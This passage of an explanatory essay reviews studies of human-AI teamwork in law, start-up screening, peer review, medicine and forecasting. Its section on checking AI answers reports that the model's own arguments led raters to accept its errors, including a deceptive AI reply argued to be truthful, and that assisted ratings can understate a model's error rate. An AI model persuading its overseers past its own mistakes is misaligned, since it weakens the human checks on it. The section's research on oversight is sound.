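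Many participants kept more than three quarters of the model's sentences in their proposals almost unchanged. The lack of an AI-alone group is therefore a serious gap, because if GPT-4 would have scored as well by itself, the employees' day of work added nothing to the proposals. Proposals written with AI also resembled one another more closely, a drawback familiar from other creative tasks.

### Memos, letters and contracts

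Legal work is closer to the analyst's memo in that the writer must apply sources accurately and a reader can check many of the claims. Early studies found modest gains in quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions on law school exams but not with complex essays.

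Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *AI-Powered Lawyering* with two tools from 2024. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on documents it finds in a legal database. The researchers released their first results in March 2025. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers randomized which tool went with which assignment, so they could compare the tools on every assignment without anyone doing the same one twice.

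LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025) gives the first results by tool:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain where significant | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Productivity gain | 34–140% | 38–115% |
| Invented facts or sources, in total | 11 | 3 |

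Quality improved on four of the six assignments, mostly those connected with lawsuits. Productivity rose most on two of the more complex ones, analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and drafting a persuasive letter. Neither tool improved quality on the only contract in the set, a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements follow standard patterns, so an assistant may have had little to add, but one contract is too few to conclude that AI doesn't help with contracts.

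Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organized and more professional. Only o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis, on three assignments. Neither tool made the work consistently more accurate, though o1-preview did so on the complaint, where students had to analyse one document in front of them. As at BCG, presentation improved more broadly than correctness, but here the students did not become less accurate overall. This suggests that the assistant is likely to help the Brazil analyst more with the figures in her folder than with facts that neither of them has been given.

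The productivity figures need some care. If productivity means quality divided by time, the largest gains in the table for o1-preview would give 1.28/0.72 = 1.78, an increase of 78 percent rather than 140. The higher figure may come from averaging each student's own ratio, since a few very fast students can greatly raise that average. Schwarcz and colleagues give a range of 50 to 130 percent in the published version.

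Vincent AI fabricated three things, about as many as students did without AI, according to the working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. A company choosing an assistant for the Brazil memo would face the same trade-off between a tool that reasons better and one that sticks to its sources, though current products usually combine the two.

A more recent trial, published in April 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already replaced by then. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 law students an unfamiliar legal question and took them through four steps, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes:

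1. They had 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo setting out the legal rule. Half the students used AI.
2. They took a short closed-book quiz without AI.
3. They had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Nobody used AI, but everyone could consult their first memo.
4. Everyone spent 20 minutes revising the second memo with AI.

Students with AI finished the first memo sooner and improved on the other group's work by 50 to 70 percent, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. That improvement is far larger than the gains from o1-preview, but the assignments and scoring differed, so the newer model may account for only part of the difference. The task also suits an assistant unusually well, because everything the students needed was in the five sources.

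The same students then wrote better second memos without AI. Schwarcz told Law360, in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that AI had helped them understand the law better. A simpler explanation is that they had better notes, since they could consult the first memo AI had helped them write. The closed-book quiz is a better test of understanding, and the researchers found that earlier use of AI had not hurt their performance on it, contrary to their prediction.

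The warning that commentators have repeated most comes from the final step, in which students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, while some with strong drafts made them worse. An assistant could well make a strong draft worse by replacing an unusual but sound argument with a standard one. But nobody revised without AI for comparison, and some of the pattern would appear even if the revisions had changed nothing. If the scores have a reliability of 0.6, a draft marked 2 points above average will, on average, score only 1.2 points above when someone marks it again, and a draft marked 2 points below will seem to improve by 0.8. To find out whether AI damages good drafts, researchers would have to give a random half of the students the same 20 minutes to revise without it.

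## Evaluating other people's work and the AI's own

When the Brazil memo is finished, a manager must decide whether it is good enough to send to the directors, and she can use an assistant for that too. Recruiters, investors, peer reviewers and people who check model output for AI companies make the same kind of judgment on a larger scale. Most of these evaluations are decision tasks with a verdict such as pass or fail, and human-AI teams have tended to do worse on decision tasks than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

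### Screening start-ups for MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff reject about half before outside judges see them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment on this first round, run between April and June 2024. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to a contest on access to health care and had 228 people screen them. Seventy-two were experts (MIT Solve's staff, judges and affiliates), and 156 were outsiders, mostly business students. All 228 were judging strangers' proposals, unlike the Procter & Gamble employees, who chose among their own ideas.

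An entry had to pass five tests. Three were fairly factual: whether a prototype existed, whether the project addressed the contest's question and whether it depended on technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's screeners regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and understandable, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The last test is close to what the manager has to ask about the Brazil memo.

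Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's pass or fail verdict on each test, or those verdicts with a written reason for each. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so the experiment measures the effect of the recommendations, not of AI help in general. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries (42 percent) because the researchers had set a demanding threshold to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half. People who didn't see its verdicts passed 68 percent.

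The table shows how often people made the same pass or fail decision as GPT-4:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 entries) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual test (11 entries) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion (17 entries) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The verdict alone moved people about as much on matters of opinion (20 points) as on factual tests (23 points). Adding reasons moved them another 12 points on matters of opinion (p = 0.006) but made no significant difference on the factual tests. This is likely because a screener can look in the application for a prototype but has no similar way to check a fluent paragraph about why an entry isn't worth a reviewer's time. The contrast comes from only 11 entries of one kind and 17 of the other, so it may partly reflect those particular entries. Overall,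 the experts were about as easily moved as the outsiders.

Lane and colleagues also suggest that screeners who engaged more closely with an entry, as measured by mouse clicks, were more willing to override GPT-4's factual rejections when they saw its reasons. Their figures don't quite support this, because more clicks still went with more rejections in that group, though the link was weaker than among people without AI. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of engagement here, since rejecting an entry took an extra click to name the test it had failed.

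### Did following the AI improve the choices?

Whether deferring to GPT-4 helped people depends on how good its advice was. MIT Solve's judges separately rated all 48 entries on innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the contest. When people saw no recommendation from GPT-4, the entries they passed scored 0.19 points higher, averaged over the four ratings, than those they rejected. The gap was 0.36 points when they saw only GPT-4's verdicts and 0.33 when they also saw its reasons. The verdicts therefore made people considerably better at telling stronger entries from weaker ones, and adding reasons brought no further improvement.

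These figures are less certain than they look because the analysis counts 3,002 separate decisions about the same 48 entries. It also gives no comparable figure for GPT-4's own 20 picks, so we can't tell whether the screeners improved the selection by disagreeing with GPT-4.

The conclusions have also changed between versions of the research. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. But according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version finds that only the bare verdicts improved decisions. With written reasons, screeners rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, reasons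 made people more likely to follow the AI without making their choices better than bare verdicts did. It is less clear whether a verdict with reasons is better than no AI.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Adding an AI-written explanation to a prediction made people rely on the prediction somewhat more but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the explanation was.

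Mistaken rejections deserve particular attention in a first round because a good entry that is rejected gets no further review. A weak entry that gets through takes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still reject it. If the appliance company used an assistant to screen its employees' suggestions for new markets, it could have someone read a random sample of the rejected ones without seeing the assistant's verdicts.

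Applicants also use AI, which changes what an evaluator can learn from their writing. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9 percent less accurate. Good writing helps evaluators identify capable applicants if capable people write better, but it helps less if ChatGPT improves weak applicants' writing more than strong applicants'. But among applicants from countries where English is not the main language, access to ChatGPT improved screening accuracy, perhaps because evaluators had been overlooking good candidates whose English was poor.

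### Feedback for peer reviewers

An assistant can also comment on a person's written evaluation without giving its own verdict. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference where researchers review submitted papers. The trial ran in October and November 2024 and used a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

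About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private comments on it. It asked reviewers to do three things:

- make vague criticism specific, for example by justifying the claim that a paper was "not novel";
- look again at parts of the paper that might already answer their questions;
- rephrase unprofessional remarks.

The researchers did not design the AI to suggest new criticisms, and they did not show it the scores the reviewer had given. Reviewers knew that the comments came from an AI and could ignore them.

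Of the 44,831 reviews, the researchers randomly selected 22,467 for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the others were already well written. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure excludes reviews that needed no feedback, while the second includes similar ones. Reviewers revised at least 5,031 of all 22,467 selected reviews, or 22 percent. The feedback therefore raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points, which is still a large effect for optional comments.

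It is less clear whether the feedback produced better reviews. Machine learning researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. But they compared each review only with its own first draft, and only for the quarter or so of reviewers who chose to revise. Reviewers in the control group who revised without feedback may have improved their reviews too. The reviews revised after feedback also grew by 80 words on average, and raters often prefer longer text.

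A specific and polite review can still be wrong about the paper. Thakkar and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment at another AI conference, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. If feedback improves reviewers' judgment, those who receive it might agree more often about which papers to accept. The trial's design allows this comparison, because for a third of the papers every review was eligible for feedback, and for another third no reviews were. Closer agreement would still be weak evidence of better judgment, since comments from the same system could push reviewers toward the same decision even if it was wrong.

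The reviewers had committed to a judgment before the system commented, and the system had no verdict for them to adopt. The manager could usefully copy this order by writing her comments on the Brazil memo first and then asking the assistant which of them are vague or already answered in the text.

### Checking an AI's answers

If the assistant wrote the memo, the manager is checking an AI's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested whether AI help makes people better at this. In July and August 2026, 416 online workers made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Every item had a reference answer, so the researchers could count how often people caught the model's mistakes, but this also means the tasks did not test open-ended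 judgement.

Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each of two kinds of help. Each panel's answer was the most common of its three answers. For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

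Panels were right on 62.5 percent of items without help, 61.7 percent with candidate answers and 64.5 percent with smaller questions. The models alone scored 65.3 percent (Sonnet) and about 63.4 percent (Gemini). The help made little difference to the panels' averages, but it considerably changed which items people got right.

On items that Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's candidate answers. On items that Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points. For 1,000 typical items, that works out as follows:

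| | Items | Panel right, no help | Panel right, candidate answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

The gain and the loss almost cancel, but the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 percent (0.347 × 36.7) to 7.1 percent (0.347 × 20.6). This share is the most that people can add to the model's accuracy. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted panel would be right on 78.0 percent of items (65.3 + 12.7). With the assisted panel, she would be right on 72.4 percent (65.3 + 7.1).

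The second kind of help followed the same pattern, although it raised overall accuracy. Panel accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right.

An average can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Without help, panels correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans for household robots. That fell to 81.2 percent when the help was candidate answers and 84.9 percent when it was smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This is a bad trade when wrongly approving a plan can injure someone and wrongly refusing one only wastes time.

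Showing people alternatives did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11 percent of the time on the deception items and 16 percent on the items about users' preferences. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, but Sonnet had written all the arguments and may have made the best case for the one it preferred.

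One deception item shows how this happened. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information about it. The reference answer is that this was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's list included that reading, but also an argument that the AI's reply was truthful, which two of the three assisted raters accepted.

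### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers call these comparisons observational because they recruited people for each condition in separate studies and cannot show that help was randomly assigned. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the results don't show which kind is better.

The overall result for candidate answers depends heavily on one set of 300 questions that required searching the web. Panel accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points when raters were given candidate answers. Without these questions, the overall loss of 0.8 points becomes a gain of about 1.3 points. Sonnet had a search tool when it answered these questions alone, but not when it helped people with them. Unassisted raters may have searched the web themselves while assisted raters relied on the list of candidate answers, but nobody recorded who used the internet.

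The reference answers are imperfect too. The researchers accepted datasets in which at least 90 percent of the answers were correct, so some of the models' apparent errors may be right answers. In one case, assisted raters lost credit for accepting a model's judgment that an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, although the transcript contained the data theft the model described. For another 800 items, raters had to choose which reply a particular user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. A rater who disagreed with that user hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

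These problems make the size of the loss uncertain, but they don't easily explain why people corrected fewer errors with both kinds of help. The researchers deliberately used items that were hard for the models and left out many tests on which models were nearly perfect. The 12.7 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often people could correct a model in ordinary use.

The researchers found and fixed two mistakes that could also affect similar experiments. On one dataset, because of older ratings, the unassisted panels had about seven members per question and the assisted panels about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so help appeared harmful when it wasn't. On another dataset, the software that read people's answers discarded 25.8 percent of the unassisted ones because of their formatting, but almost none from people working through smaller questions. This difference accounted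 for most of the apparent benefit of using smaller questions on that dataset.

### Human ratings that train and test models

Developers use ratings like these to train models as well as check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kinds of answer they prefer. As answers become longer and more technical, people without help may be unable to judge them, so developers have good reason to give raters an assistant. The difficulty is that the assistant is often the model being rated, or a similar one.

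If a developer used the panels' answers in the table to correct Sonnet, the unassisted panels would correct 127 wrong answers and reject 155 right ones for every 1,000 items. The assisted panels would correct 71 and reject 107. The assisted ratings contain fewer false alarms, but little more than half as many useful corrections. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy, which was 62.5 percent for the unassisted panels and 61.7 percent for the assisted ones, would think the two sets of ratings were interchangeable.

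Mistakes that raters share with the model also do more harm than scattered ones, which largely cancel out over thousands of examples. Training on shared mistakes rewards the model for what it already gets wrong.

The same problem can make a model look better in a test than it is. If all 1,000 items were yes-or-no questions, unassisted panels would disagree with Sonnet on 127 + 155 = 282 of them and assisted panels on 71 + 107 = 178. If the developer counted every disagreement as an error by Sonnet, switching to assisted panels would lower Sonnet's measured error rate from 28 to 18 percent, while its real error rate stayed at 35 percent.

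Raters may also stop admitting that they can't tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could leave unanswered, and designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence was nearly twice as high. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments show what happens when a model fails, not how AI affects accuracy in general. Still, "I can't tell" is useful to a developer because it marks an answer that needs a more expert reviewer.

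Using a second model as the checker is cheaper than using people, but models tend to fail on the same items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's correctness and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between a model's and an unassisted human panel's. Someone who always knew which of two answers to trust would be right on 74.9 percent of items when choosing between the two models, and on 78 or 79 percent when choosing between one model and a panel. People can therefore be a more useful check than a second model even when they are less accurate.

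In practice, no one can always tell which answer to trust. The researchers tested rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Better models create another problem, because checking becomes tedious when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. In a simplified case, suppose checking an answer takes 50 cents' worth of a rater's effort, and the developer can reward her only when she catches an error. To make checking worthwhile, the reward has to be at least $5 if 10 percent of answers are wrong, and at least $50 if 1 percent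 are.

Developers can make assisted ratings more useful by changing what raters see. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites earlier research that found people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but not its own verdict. The paper also suggests collecting the rater's own judgment before showing any advice, but it didn't test either approach.

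Whatever help raters get, developers should measure how often they catch the model's errors, separately from their overall accuracy. When the work has no answer key, developers need to plant errors. The appliance company could change a tariff or leave out a major competitor in some old memos, then give them to managers with an assistant's favourable review that misses the flaw. Other managers would get the same memos without the review. If the first group catches far fewer flaws, the company knows that its managers are trusting the assistant too much. Planted flaws also give checkers more to find. If they bring the error rate from 1 percent back up to 10 percent, the reward in the example falls from $50 to $5. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than an assistant's real mistakes, so a good result is only moderately reassuring.

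## Judging uncertain cases in medicine and forecasting

Much like the analyst writing about Brazil, a doctor choosing a treatment has to decide before anyone knows how things will turn out, and other good doctors might decide differently. Researchers can still score such judgments. In medicine they use rubrics agreed on by specialists, and in forecasting they check predictions against later events. Several of their experiments also scored the AI alone.

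### Two trials with physicians

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid in November and December 2023. They gave 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Everyone could use a search engine and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

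For each case, the physicians named their three leading diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored each part. The final diagnosis was worth only two points, and a plausible one earned some credit even if it was not the best.

A second trial, run from November 2023 to April 2024, covered "management", meaning decisions about tests and treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians an hour for up to five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Management cases often have several acceptable answers. For example, if a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, the best next step may be an immediate biopsy for someone who is unlikely to come back, another kind of scan for someone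 who dreads invasive procedures, or repeated imaging for someone who does not have long to live.

Five people, four of them doctors from outside the research team, agreed on a rubric for each case that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable and deducted none for wrong answers. The rubrics were meant to be as thorough as possible, so a good answer need not cover everything in them, and a score of 40 percent is not a fail.

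| | Diagnosis (median score) | Management (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Estimated benefit to physicians, in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Change in time per case | −82 seconds (not significant) | +119 seconds |

GPT-4 barely helped the physicians with diagnosis, and those who used it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. On management, it raised their scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4's score there comes from only 25 answers, so the true difference could be anywhere from 9 points in GPT-4's favour to 7 points in the assisted physicians' favour.

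A rubric that never deducts points favours long answers. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the version of the management trial published in 2025, reports that adjusting for answer length reduces the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7, which is still statistically significant. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a physician who thinks of another sound reason has to write a longer answer to include it.

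The rubric also could not detect dangerous advice, so the researchers rated harm separately. Answers with a medium likelihood of harm were less common with GPT-4 (8.5 percent against 11.4), but answers with a high likelihood were slightly more common (4.2 percent against 2.9), and the rate of severe harm was almost the same. These ratings do not support the claim in *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an announcement from one of the hospitals involved, that physicians with chatbots "made safer decisions".

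### Why the two results differ

The management trial is evidence that GPT-4 helps with diagnosis as well as treatment decisions. The trial included some diagnostic questions, and GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on those by 12.1 points, compared with 6.1 points on the management decisions.

The 4.5-point gap between the two benefits could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.6 points. The diagnostic trial had only 25 physicians in each group, and the interval around its estimate includes a benefit of 6.5 points.

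Assisted physicians fell far short of GPT-4 on diagnosis but not on management, which is the more puzzling difference. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone. But they also did this in the management trial, where the physicians also had little training in prompting, so prompting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

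Scoring could partly explain why GPT-4 helped physicians with management questions but not with diagnosis. On a management question, a physician could add GPT-4's good points to her own and get credit for both. On a diagnosis, she could list only three possibilities and choose one final answer, so accepting a suggestion often meant dropping an idea of her own. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* mentions the information available to the physicians as another possible reason. The management cases arrived in sections, which may have encouraged physicians to consult GPT-4 again at each step. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the diagnostic trial did not measure why physicians failed to benefit.

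### Members of the public

The physicians worked from cases that clinicians had already written up, but patients have to describe their problem themselves and may not know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command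 R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. When participants talked to the same models, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations. Participants named one in their final answers in less than 34.5 percent of cases. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

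The first loss came partly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together suggest bleeding around the brain, but only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

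The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action is a fairer comparison, since every answer had to be one of five options. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time, and the people using them at most 44.2 percent. This gap is much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

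People with a model chose what to do about as well as the control group, but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group named one in a little under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The result might not hold for newer models, and a control group would now see AI-written answers in its search results.

Testing a model with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more broadly that tests usually begin with a case someone has already put into words, so they skip the stage at which patients need the most help. It cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within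 a day or two, instead of going to the emergency department, in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also became less urgent if the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

The analyst could have the same problem if she describes the Brazilian market to the assistant in her own words. Giving the assistant the whole folder would prevent the first loss but not the second.

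### Physicians with GPT-5

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5 (2025), on hard kidney cases. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, each worked through up to ten cases. Participants in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could change their answer. A case counted as solved if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

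Participants without AI solved 37.2 percent of cases, those with AI solved 57.5 percent, and GPT-5 alone solved 77.1 percent. Participants with AI therefore scored about 20 points higher than those without it (augmentation) and about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone (negative synergy).

The AI group's first answers were right 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the control group. Participants in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. Comparing only their first and final answers would have shown a gain of 32 points, instead of the 20-point gain over the control group.

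Most of the remaining gap came from good advice that participants didn't take. In 178 cases, their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and they corrected their answer in 85. Of 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. These participants would have done better by trusting GPT-5 more, unlike the Boston consultants, whom GPT-4 led to a wrong recommendation.

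The gap between the team and the AI alone has not closed since the first Goh trial. It was 16 points with GPT-4 and 20 with GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than unassisted physicians, but physicians who used it gained only 2 points. GPT-5 scored 40 points higher, and its users gained 20. On these figures, the newer assistant helped its users much more.

The comparison is rough because the two trials differed in more than the model. The control group in the kidney trial had no search engine or reference sites, which probably made the benefit of GPT-5 larger. Other recent results suggest that the setting matters. *From Tool to Teammate* tested teams in which either the physician or a customized GPT-4 went first. The teams scored 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for physicians with conventional resources and 90 percent for the AI alone. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial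 in a lower-middle-income country where physicians first took a course on using AI, then scored 71.4 percent with a model and 42.6 percent without it.

Written cases probably also make the AI look better than it would in practice, because they contain selected facts about a single diagnosis without the irrelevant details in a real patient's records. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which models beat people in only a third of head-to-head tests, and less often when the tasks were realistic or the clinicians were experienced.

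### A good forecaster and a bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked online participants on 21 November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. The final sample was 991 people, each with one of three chatbots.

Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told one to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They told the other, which they called "noisy", to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. Neither had internet access, and the model's training data ended in April 2023. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model told not to make forecasts.

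Forecasts were scored by their distance from the true number. If someone predicts 12,000 arrivals and 10,000 people arrive, the error is 2,000. To put different questions on one scale, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. If that standard deviation is 4,000, the score is 0.5. Lower scores are better. The researchers also limited the influence of extreme errors, since participants could enter any number.

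| Error (lower is better) | Weaker model | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group's median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, the average error was 24 percent lower with the superforecasting assistant than with the weaker model, and 28 percent lower with the noisy assistant. This is odd, because when the researchers asked both assistants for direct predictions, the noisy one was further from the truth on every question. It overestimated migrant arrivals by 471 percent, compared with 20 percent for the superforecasting assistant.

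One question, about bitcoin's "hash rate" (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), produced much of this result. Many participants seem to have given something closer to bitcoin's price in dollars. If the true value were 500 million, forecasts of 40,000 and 4 million would both be off by almost 500 million, so only much higher forecasts could score well. The noisy group's median forecast was about 100,000 times as high as the others', and Schoenegger and colleagues are unsure why. The superforecasting assistant's own prediction was only 49 percent too low, so its users could have done much better by copying it.

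Without that question, the superforecasting assistant does better than the other assistant, as one would expect. But the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results. Although nearly a thousand people took part, the experiment had only six questions, so one confusing question could reverse the ranking of the two assistants.

When the bitcoin question was excluded, people with the noisy assistant had a lower average error than the control group, but their median forecast was less accurate. The assistant, though a bad forecaster itself, may have helped people who would otherwise have been very wrong while making more sensible forecasts worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause of the improvement.

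The experiment also can't show whether people forecast better with an assistant than alone, because nobody worked alone. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a weaker chatbot so that everyone would have to open one and think about the questions. Otherwise, the groups with assistants might have done better just because they put in more effort. But the weaker model could have made people's forecasts worse, which would exaggerate the benefit of the stronger ones. The researchers consider such harm unlikely but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

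### Forecasting since 2025

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) included people without AI. Her pilot study used 30 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The outcomes became known between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants discussed the questions in groups of three but made their own forecasts. Some groups had one of four AI models: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro.

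Ming used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ming multiplied it by 100, and lower scores are better. An analyst who gives Brazil a 40 percent chance of success scores 16 if it fails and 36 if it succeeds. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 25.

People without AI scored 14.7, and the four models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people who had AI into three types according to how they used it:

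- The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4.
- The 9 who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50 percent every time.
- The 9 who went back and forth with it, questioning and adding to its reasoning, scored 3.8.

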